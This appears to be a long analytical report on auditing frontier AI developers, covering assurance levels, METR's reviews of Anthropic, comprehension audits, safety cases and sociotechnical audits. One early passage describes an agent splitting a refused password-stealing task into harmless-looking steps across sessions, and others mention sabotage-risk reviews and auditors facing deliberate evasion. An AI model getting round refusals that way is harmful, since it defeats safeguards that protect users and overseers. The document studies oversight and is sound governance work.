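An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. A developer's public chatbot might pass every test while the auditor never sees the newer model used by the company's engineers, which has fewer filters and permission to change the company's code. The hiring vendor that submitted only its warehouse product for audit created the same problem on a smaller scale.

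Configuration drift occurs when the software around a model changes but the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor tests a model that can only write text, and a month later the developer connects it to a web browser and a payment system. The audit report still names the right model, but its findings no longer describe the product customers use.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to write a password-stealing program when a user asks for one in a single chat, but an agent built on the same model could split the job into harmless-looking steps, complete each in a separate session and combine the results. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

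The last error concerns mismatched security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

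They therefore want a lead auditor to examine the company's models and the systems built on them together with its governance and computing hardware. Records of hardware use may reveal a training run or internal system that nobody mentioned. The auditor needs to examine governance partly to learn who wrote the internal documents used in the audit and what incentives the writers had.

These examples make a good case that narrow audits can mislead, but they don't show that an auditor can reach a sound conclusion about a whole company. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a standard way of combining the evidence, perhaps a safety case for the organisation, and that no accepted set of criteria for frontier audits is detailed enough. Under the DSA, a single failed obligation makes the overall audit opinion negative, so the conclusion can depend heavily on how the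 findings are combined.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A company-wide audit can be shallow or deep, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as predicted in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
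| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depended on significant investment starting soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The developer lets the auditor send requests to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The developer also supplies an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, spends a limited time trying to provoke bad behaviour and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. The auditor would typically conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system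 could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could not detect abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, gaps between the documents and practice, or a system the developer hadn't disclosed.

An AAL-2 auditor looks at company practices as well as one or more systems. The developer provides samples of its logs, records of how it allocates computing power, its safety cases and its past incidents, and lets the auditor interview staff from several departments. The auditor can see the scores the model gives to possible next words, which provide more information than the words it produces. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, compares its release checklists with what people did, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using. The auditor might then report having reproduced the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that staff followed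 the release procedure. The auditor could still miss problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs and long-running concealment.

AAL-3 is closer to permanent oversight. Several audit firms work with the company for years, with full access to its models, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any system or decision. They could conclude that they can see every major training run and that the company's computing records rule out an undisclosed run above an agreed size. The auditors could still be fooled if someone compromised the monitoring system or several parties colluded.

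At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report unaccounted-for computing power. Ordinary auditing has no such level, so Brundage and colleagues borrowed from the verification of arms control treaties. They think AAL-4 may eventually help the United States and China check each other's compliance with AI safety standards. In their sample conclusion, cryptographic logs and hardware checks confirm compliance with an agreed cap on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it. A completely new method of evasion, or chips altered before delivery, might still defeat the auditors. In the paper's summary, Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at this level "can rule out" materially significant deception, which is a stronger claim than their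 detailed description supports.

### What auditors take on trust

Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they are poorly placed to find fraud. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions on direct evidence but assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If a developer trained a second model in another data centre and kept it out of its records, auditors at either level could finish the audit without learning that the model existed.

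Brundage and colleagues currently recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those within about three months of the best systems. Yet they argue for audits partly because companies with strong commercial incentives should not be "grading their own homework". An audit that presumes honesty can still correct a company's wishful thinking, and to defeat it a developer would have to falsify or hide records, which is riskier than writing an optimistic press release. But an investor who read the words "moderate assurance" might not realise that the auditor had assumed the company was telling the truth.

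The scale is also harder to use than the accountants' two levels because it combines three things that need not go together. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give limited or reasonable assurance about the same claim, and only the amount of work and the strength of the conclusion change. From AAL-1 to AAL-4, the auditor becomes more confident, covers more of the company and trusts its managers less. An auditor might have excellent evidence for one narrow claim, such as that a company kept a particular training run below a set size, and no evidence about anything else, but the AAL alone would not show this.

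### METR's work at Anthropic

Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check on the readiness forecasts. The AAL-1 forecast was unlikely to fail, because Brundage and colleagues counted an existing review among the first examples. In that review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's staff said at the time that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

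METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that a report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that, in METR's view, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

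AAL-2 was forecast for early to mid-2026. The best candidate came a little later, when METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" during that period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

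The resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR described its access as unprecedented, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic supplied measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it provided free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

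Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which on a simple reading means the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

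Public reporting of the result dropped some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the article's opening summary did not limit the claim to well-specified tasks. This resembles the expectation gap in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit assures more than it does.

METR also checked a claim Anthropic had already published in its August risk report, that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)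 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2, normally trivial, could be material here because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that the company had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An outsider with only the August report could not have known how close the company's own estimate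 was to the threshold.

#### Redactions and refusals

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that such details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

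Readers of company accounts don't see the auditor's working papers either, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can inspect them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and would send disputes about redactions to an arbitrator or a standard-setter. METR's readers had neither protection. They could consider METR's reputation and its earlier criticism of Anthropic, which are useful evidence about the auditor but don't let anyone check the finding.

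Anthropic could also refuse requests. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Whether or not Anthropic had a good reason, the assessment provides no assurance about how the company allocated its computing power.

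#### Which level the assessment resembles

The assessment came closest to AAL-2 in METR's access to records and people. Its eleven weeks also just about meet a requirement for months of work. But an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. It could recalculate the trend from Anthropic's scores but could not rerun the tests to check those scores. Someone at the company who had inflated the scores might have misled METR without leaving an obvious trace, although the interviews and other internal data would have made this harder.

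Its scope was also much narrower than that of a company-wide audit. METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed. It did not examine whether thieves could steal the weights or whether users were becoming dependent on Claude. We would describe it as an investigation of one question, with much of the access of AAL-2 but not enough independent testing or breadth to be an audit of Anthropic at that level.

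On this evidence, the AAL-2 forecast was somewhat optimistic. The access became possible at one leading company within a few months of the predicted date, but by December 2026 it was not clear that the company had undergone the full audit meant to accompany it. Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks harder still, because auditors would need authority to examine anything and an oversight body would have to receive their unredacted reports. Anthropic's arrangement with METR could develop in that direction, but in autumn 2026 the company still decided which requests to grant and what METR could publish.

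### Are there claims worth auditing?

Brundage and colleagues' definition begins with verifying what companies claim. About six weeks before the Anthropic assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such verification was premature for the risk of humans losing control of AI. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra said that companies' statements about this risk were too general to prove or disprove, and that no company had made public claims covering all the important questions. For example, developers report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

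Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk, looking for new ways to test them, and publishing as much evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy what works, outside scientists could dispute the interpretation, and everyone could see which evaluators were careful. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

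This objection is strongest where nobody knows how to measure the risk. It matters less for claims an auditor can already check against records, such as "staff ran these four tests before release". Brundage and colleagues also partly account for it, since they want auditors to choose their own methods and measures rather than only test the company's. Their main disagreement with Cotra is about secrecy. They accept that much of the evidence will stay private and try to make the auditor trustworthy, while Cotra wants readers to be able to judge the evidence themselves. METR's assessment was the kind of investigation Cotra had in mind, but because of the redactions, readers still mostly had to trust the auditor.

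### When a company does not understand its own work

Staff interviewed by an auditor may lie or make honest mistakes. They may also not know how something works because an AI wrote it and they approved it without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that existing audits, including the four AALs, would not test for this lack of understanding.

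They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can supervise and approve the work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these do not cover what staff understand.

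In a comprehension audit, proposed in October 2026, an independent auditor based inside the company picks an important piece of work, such as a change to the way it trains a model. The work could consist of hundreds of code changes or the output of hundreds of AI agents, provided that someone is accountable for the whole. After studying it, the auditor questions the people responsible in a meeting, much as examiners do in a thesis defence, and they are not allowed to use AI while answering. No single person has to know everything, but every key aspect must be understood by someone in the room.

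How much they need to know depends on the subject:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it.
- They need to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

The auditor grades the team. If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and could have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues consider this automatic stop the main new idea, since existing proposals either measure automation without setting a limit or set limits on what models can do.

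There is better evidence for the problem than for the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while human reviewers made fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comment counts are an imperfect measure, because a reviewer may understand good code and have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI impaired programmers' understanding of a new software library. Neither result tests whether an oral examination would help, but Bodkin and colleagues expect that it would make staff more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

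A good test would assign some teams to these examinations and others to work as usual, then compare the serious defects each group let through. It should also measure whether different auditors give the same team the same grade. Without that consistency, "thorough understanding" would fail the accountants' requirement for reliable criteria, and a company would have good reason to resist stopping work over a low grade.

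Sampling limits what auditors could find even if their grades were consistent. Suppose nobody properly understood 10% of a company's contributions. An auditor who examined 20 contributions at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the problem affected only one contribution in a thousand, the chance would be about 2%. Auditors would pick important work rather than work at random, which should improve these odds if they can tell in advance which work is important.

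For now, the auditor can usually find someone to question. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI begins to do such work alone, a company that holds comprehension audits would have to slow down until its staff could explain the results, or stop holding the audits.

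## The case for assurance as a structured safety argument

Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors of a whole AI company might combine their findings in a safety case. A safety case sets out why a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence for each step, so that others can look for faults in the reasoning. Safety engineers have written safety cases for decades in industries where a failure can kill people. An assurance case has the same form but can be about any property, such as fairness or accuracy.

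Britain turned to safety cases because fixed rules had worked badly. In the 1970s, a UK committee on health and safety at work found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The UK then required operators to assess and control their own risks and to commission independent audits, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report. The approach later spread to offshore oil platforms and railways.

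### Why a certificate of conformity is not enough

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes conformance to a specification from fitness for purpose, which is whether a system does what people need in the setting where they use it. A certificate shows only conformance, and specifications often omit what their writers took for granted. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its last code release in February and had released only data since. Even if that code check was sound, it gave no grounds for confidence in the new file.

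Relying on separate approvals can also lead to an abstraction error. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) describes a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board while a security team tests its software for familiar weaknesses. Neither group considers that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding misleading images to its camera. Anyone arguing that the whole robot was safe would have to explain why the two approvals were enough, so a reader would be more likely to notice the gap.

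### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has five main parts:

- **Claim:** a statement about the system that is true or false. The top claim is the one that readers ultimately care about, and supporting claims sit beneath it.
- **Evidence:** facts that bear on a claim, such as test results or logs.
- **Argument:** the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- **Assumption:** something the argument takes as true without proving it.
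- **Defeater:** a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as new logs in which the hiring tool's ratio is 75%. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as a missing month in the vendor's logs.

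Suppose a warehouse company wants to use the hiring tool for a year. The vendor's top claim is that, at this company and over the next twelve months, the tool will recommend women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. A small case for it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio was 83% last year | An auditor's recalculation from the logs | The logs include every applicant | Employers remember applicants who are not in the logs |
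| The company will get the same version of the tool | Release records and a contract that bars unannounced updates | The records list every change | The vendor retrained the model without changing the version number |
| The company's applicants resemble last year's | A comparison of the company's past applications with the logs | The company will keep recruiting in the same places | The company is about to open a site in another region |
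| The company will use the tool as last year's customers did | The vendor's installation guide, which gives the default settings | The company will keep the defaults | Recruiters plan to set a stricter threshold |

The argument is that if last year's ratio was correct, and the tool, the applicants and the settings stay much the same, next year's ratio should also be above 80%. An audit of the 83% figure provides evidence only that last year's ratio was correct.

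### When sound evidence fails to support the claim

Suppose the auditor's recalculation is correct, and the tool recommended 30% of women and 36% of men. The warehouse company has far more applicants than it can interview, so it raises the threshold until the tool recommends 12% of men. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, the tool will now recommend about 9% of women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's will fall from 83% to 75%.

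This happens because last year's rates imply that women's average score is about 0.17 standard deviations below men's, and a gap of that size has a larger proportional effect at higher thresholds. The software hasn't changed and every number in the audit is correct, but the top claim is false. The mistake was inferring the result at a strict threshold from evidence collected at the default one.

Under Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, the vendor could not rely on the case at this point. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim unsupported, along with every claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby require the engineers either to refute the defeater or to show that it poses negligible risk and accept it as a residual doubt.

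The vendor could try to refute the defeater by applying the stricter threshold to last year's scores, but here that would confirm the problem. The vendor would then have to limit its claim to the default threshold, prevent customers from changing the setting, or improve the tool.

### How recent AI projects have used the method

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, propose assurance cases for all military systems that use AI. Every case would have the same top claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life and within its defined scope. Developers would first write the supporting claims and decide what evidence they need. They would then test and improve the system until the relevant stakeholders accepted the case, and reassess it after deployment. They could reuse evidence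 from existing safety and security reviews, which Kapusta and colleagues hope would speed up the work.

The framework is only a proposal. It contains no worked case, and according to its conclusion, practical use will require more detail. It defines a system as "assured" when stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case. In CDEI's terms, this describes trust rather than trustworthiness, and a poor case could meet the definition if it persuaded the stakeholders.

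*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current testing could support such claims about AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents and identified eight assumptions behind them.

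One assumption is that testers can infer a system's behavior from the behavior of its parts. In a hypothetical scenario, a planning system assigns the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent returns a valid plan, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where forces will be and when. The claim that the combined plan will work is therefore false, even though every claim supporting it is true.

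Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about whole systems of agents. Narrower claims may be possible once testing methods mature, for example that an agent is reliable in one advisory role under stated conditions. They did not test any systems, and mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing descriptions of agents with descriptions of testing methods. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They propose ten claims for future assurance cases, but none covers whether human supervisors can keep control.

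The most developed example comes from air traffic control. NATS, which manages most UK air traffic, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on a digital twin, a simulation that uses real data to represent part of UK airspace. Researchers use it to train and test AI air traffic controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a case that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for this purpose. Its four lines of argument cover the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to AI agents, and each depends on the one before it.

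Keane and colleagues worked through two detailed claims with evidence. One is that the language model GPT-5 can create the traffic scenario a user asks for. They required a perfect score on benchmarks that varied, for example, the number of aircraft from 2 to 30. GPT-5 achieved this for scenarios without conflicts between aircraft, after automated feedback on its mistakes.

The other claim is that simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s resemble real ones. Keane and colleagues compared the simulations with flights they had kept out of the training data. On one measure, the distributions of descent times differed by about 32 seconds. But they set no limit beyond which the simulation would count as too inaccurate, and they judged the match partly by eye. The evidence therefore shows how close the simulation is to reality, but without a suitable criterion it can't show whether that is close enough.

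Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Much of their case describes evidence they still need to collect. They also state their assumptions. An outside reviewer could start with the one they suspect may be wrong, which is that they can assure the twin separately from the AI agents connected to it.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A regulator has to decide whether a case is strong enough, and a percentage would make this easier. One simple way to calculate it is to estimate confidence in each supporting claim and multiply the results. If we were 95% confident in each of the hiring tool's four supporting claims, and the claims were independent, our confidence in all four would be about 81% (0.95⁴). With 20 such claims, it would be about 36%.

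In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend this method for general use, though they once used it. They found that it always gives very low confidence in the top claim and that its result depends little on how the argument works. Suppose an auditor checks the same figure in two ways, and each check has a 10% chance of missing an error. If the misses are independent, both checks will miss an error only 1% of the time, so the second check should increase confidence. The method would instead multiply 90% by 90%, reducing confidence to 81%. If both checks use the same incomplete logs, however, the second may add almost nothing.

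Their new method uses different formulas for different relationships between claims. They would apply it only after reviewers had checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters.

Herd and colleagues replace the single percentage with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), they calculate these from *r* favourable results and *s* unfavourable ones, usually as follows:

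belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A single figure of 50% could describe either nine good results and nine bad ones or no results at all. The first case gives 0.45 belief, 0.45 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty, while the second gives an uncertainty of 1.

Herd and colleagues invented an example in which complete belief in the evidence produced only 0.86 belief in the top claim, because they had assigned a belief of 0.95 to each inference. They admit that some of their calculations require the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other, and that AI developers often violate this condition by taking several measurements from one dataset.

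Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve earlier methods for scoring confidence in a safety argument and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible answers. Only two had any empirical assessment. The reviewers concluded that such methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids these counterexamples, but researchers would still have to compare its confidence scores with later failures to learn whether the scores predict them.

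Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. But they note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' concerns about the space shuttle's seals. For now, we think numbers are more useful for finding weak steps in one argument than for setting a pass mark. A pass mark would also give developers a reason to adjust their estimates, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

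### Nimrod and confirmation bias

Developers who write their own safety cases may look for evidence of what they already believe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), describes how BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

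According to extracts from the inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but Haddon-Cave found that it "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

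The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised the method more generally for encouraging confirmation bias, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. The hiring vendor could easily make the same mistake as the Nimrod team. If customers had used the tool for years without complaint, the vendor's staff might collect evidence that it was fair and not ask what happens at a stricter threshold.

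Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that engineers can reduce the bias by searching for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes doing this with counterclaims and counter-cases. A reviewer of the hiring tool could try to build the best case that the ratio will fall below 80%, which would give them a reason to ask which customers had changed the settings. Reviewers could also consult *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies defeaters from public safety cases, though its usefulness to reviewers is untested.

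A long list of defeaters can be misleading. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that engineers have considered and dealt with. A developer could exploit this by listing many weak objections and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* therefore recommends recording the severity of each defeater and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so reviewers can check the reasoning.

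Independent reviewers are more likely than developers to look for serious defeaters, but independence does not guarantee that they will. The Nimrod inquiry criticised both the independent adviser, QinetiQ, and the ministry for failing to ask "intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Reviewers also need the expertise to find defeaters, instructions to look for them and the authority to withhold approval. METR had some of these when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but it could not block a release.

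Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. In a speech about the inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled recommending the name "Risk Cases" to discourage writers from assuming from the start that a system is safe. The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. There is still little evidence about how well safety cases work in general. *Safety Cases*, a review of the research, treats their effectiveness as a mostly unanswered question.

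### Comparison with auditing

Fixed criteria make audits easier to compare. A buyer can put two hiring vendors' results side by side if both were audited against the same 80% criterion. If each vendor writes its own assurance case, one might make a claim about recommendation rates and the other about how often its tool overlooks qualified women, and the buyer would have to study both arguments and decide which claim mattered more. Giving every case the same top claim, as Kapusta and colleagues propose, would not solve this, because each military programme would still decide for itself which risks were unacceptable.

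A tailored argument is more useful when a system is so new that nobody has written good criteria for it. The designers of a planning system with three agents can argue that the agents' plans are compatible, even if no standard covers the problem. But two competent reviewers might disagree about whether a defeater is serious, and under the accountants' test, criteria are reliable only if they produce reasonably consistent results.

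The two methods can also support each other. In the hiring example, an audit supplies the evidence for last year's ratio, and the assurance case covers what else must be true before an employer can rely on it. An auditor could also check the case itself against fixed criteria, such as whether the vendor recorded every defeater that reviewers raised and gave a reason for each one it dismissed. The results would be comparable across vendors, but someone would still have to judge the argument, including whether those reasons were any good. Haddon-Cave listed "audits of process only" among the faults of the military's safety cases.

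## The case for auditing the social setting and answering to those affected

In the hiring example, one employer's stricter threshold lowered the ratio from 83% to 75% without any change to the software. Some researchers think AI systems do most of their harm this way, through how people use them in a particular setting. If so, an auditor who examines only the software would miss most of the harm.

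Whether an applicant gets an interview depends on recruiters as well as the tool. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to one employer, and the tool recommends 300 of the women and 360 of the men. Recruiters then interview 70% of the recommended women (210) and 80% of the recommended men (288). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is still 83% for recommendations, but it is 73% for interviews. An auditor with perfect logs from the tool could confirm the vendor's figure but could not calculate the ratio for interviews, because only the employer has those records.

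In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. They call treating software as fair or unfair apart from its setting an abstraction error, a term Brundage and colleagues use for mistakes about whole companies. The paper describes five traps for designers, which auditors can also fall into.

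| Trap | The mistake | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that has to be fair | The vendor counts recommendations, but recruiters choose whom to interview |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a new setting without checking that it still suits | The vendor sells its warehouse tool to a hospital |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the full meaning of a social idea | The employer assumes that any ratio above 80% is fair |
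| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Recruiters stop reading applications with low scores |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must involve technology | Few women apply because the employer advertises in the wrong places |

Their main example of the framing trap is software that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Its designers might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparities will stay below a set limit. But judges follow the software's recommendations inconsistently. Accepting only some of them in effect moves the threshold, so the guarantee may no longer hold. If the judges' departures from the recommendations are biased, the guarantee may be meaningless.

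The formalism trap affects the 80% criterion too. In American law, showing a ratio below 80% is only the first step in a discriminatory-effects case. The employer can reply that its test is job-related and necessary for the business. The person suing can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A tool with a ratio of 75% may therefore be lawful, and an auditor who treated the threshold as the whole test would get the law wrong.

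Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include every social influence in an analysis. They recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, and stating where the boundary of the analysis lies. They explain how the social setting can make a guarantee fail, but do not measure how often this happens.

Some harms that look social are also visible in a system's data, if the auditor chooses the right criterion. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount a 2019 study of an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs rather than their medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A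 closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately could have passed it. But an auditor could have found the problem without watching doctors at work, by comparing the algorithm's scores with how sick patients were. Better criteria would fix some of the failures of software audits, but others, like the gap in interview rates, require evidence from outside the software.

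### Auditing users as well as the algorithm

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for collecting some of that evidence. (Its lead author, Michelle Lam of Stanford University, is not the Lam of the criterion audit.) The paper defines a sociotechnical audit as the combination of an algorithm audit, in which researchers vary a system's inputs and observe its outputs, and a user audit, in which they vary what the system shows people and observe how those people respond.

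They tried the method on online advertising, using a browser extension they had built. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week, the extension recorded the ads in each person's browser. In the second, it replaced them with real ads that advertisers had aimed at a randomly chosen partner, so the main difference was that the ads were meant for someone else.

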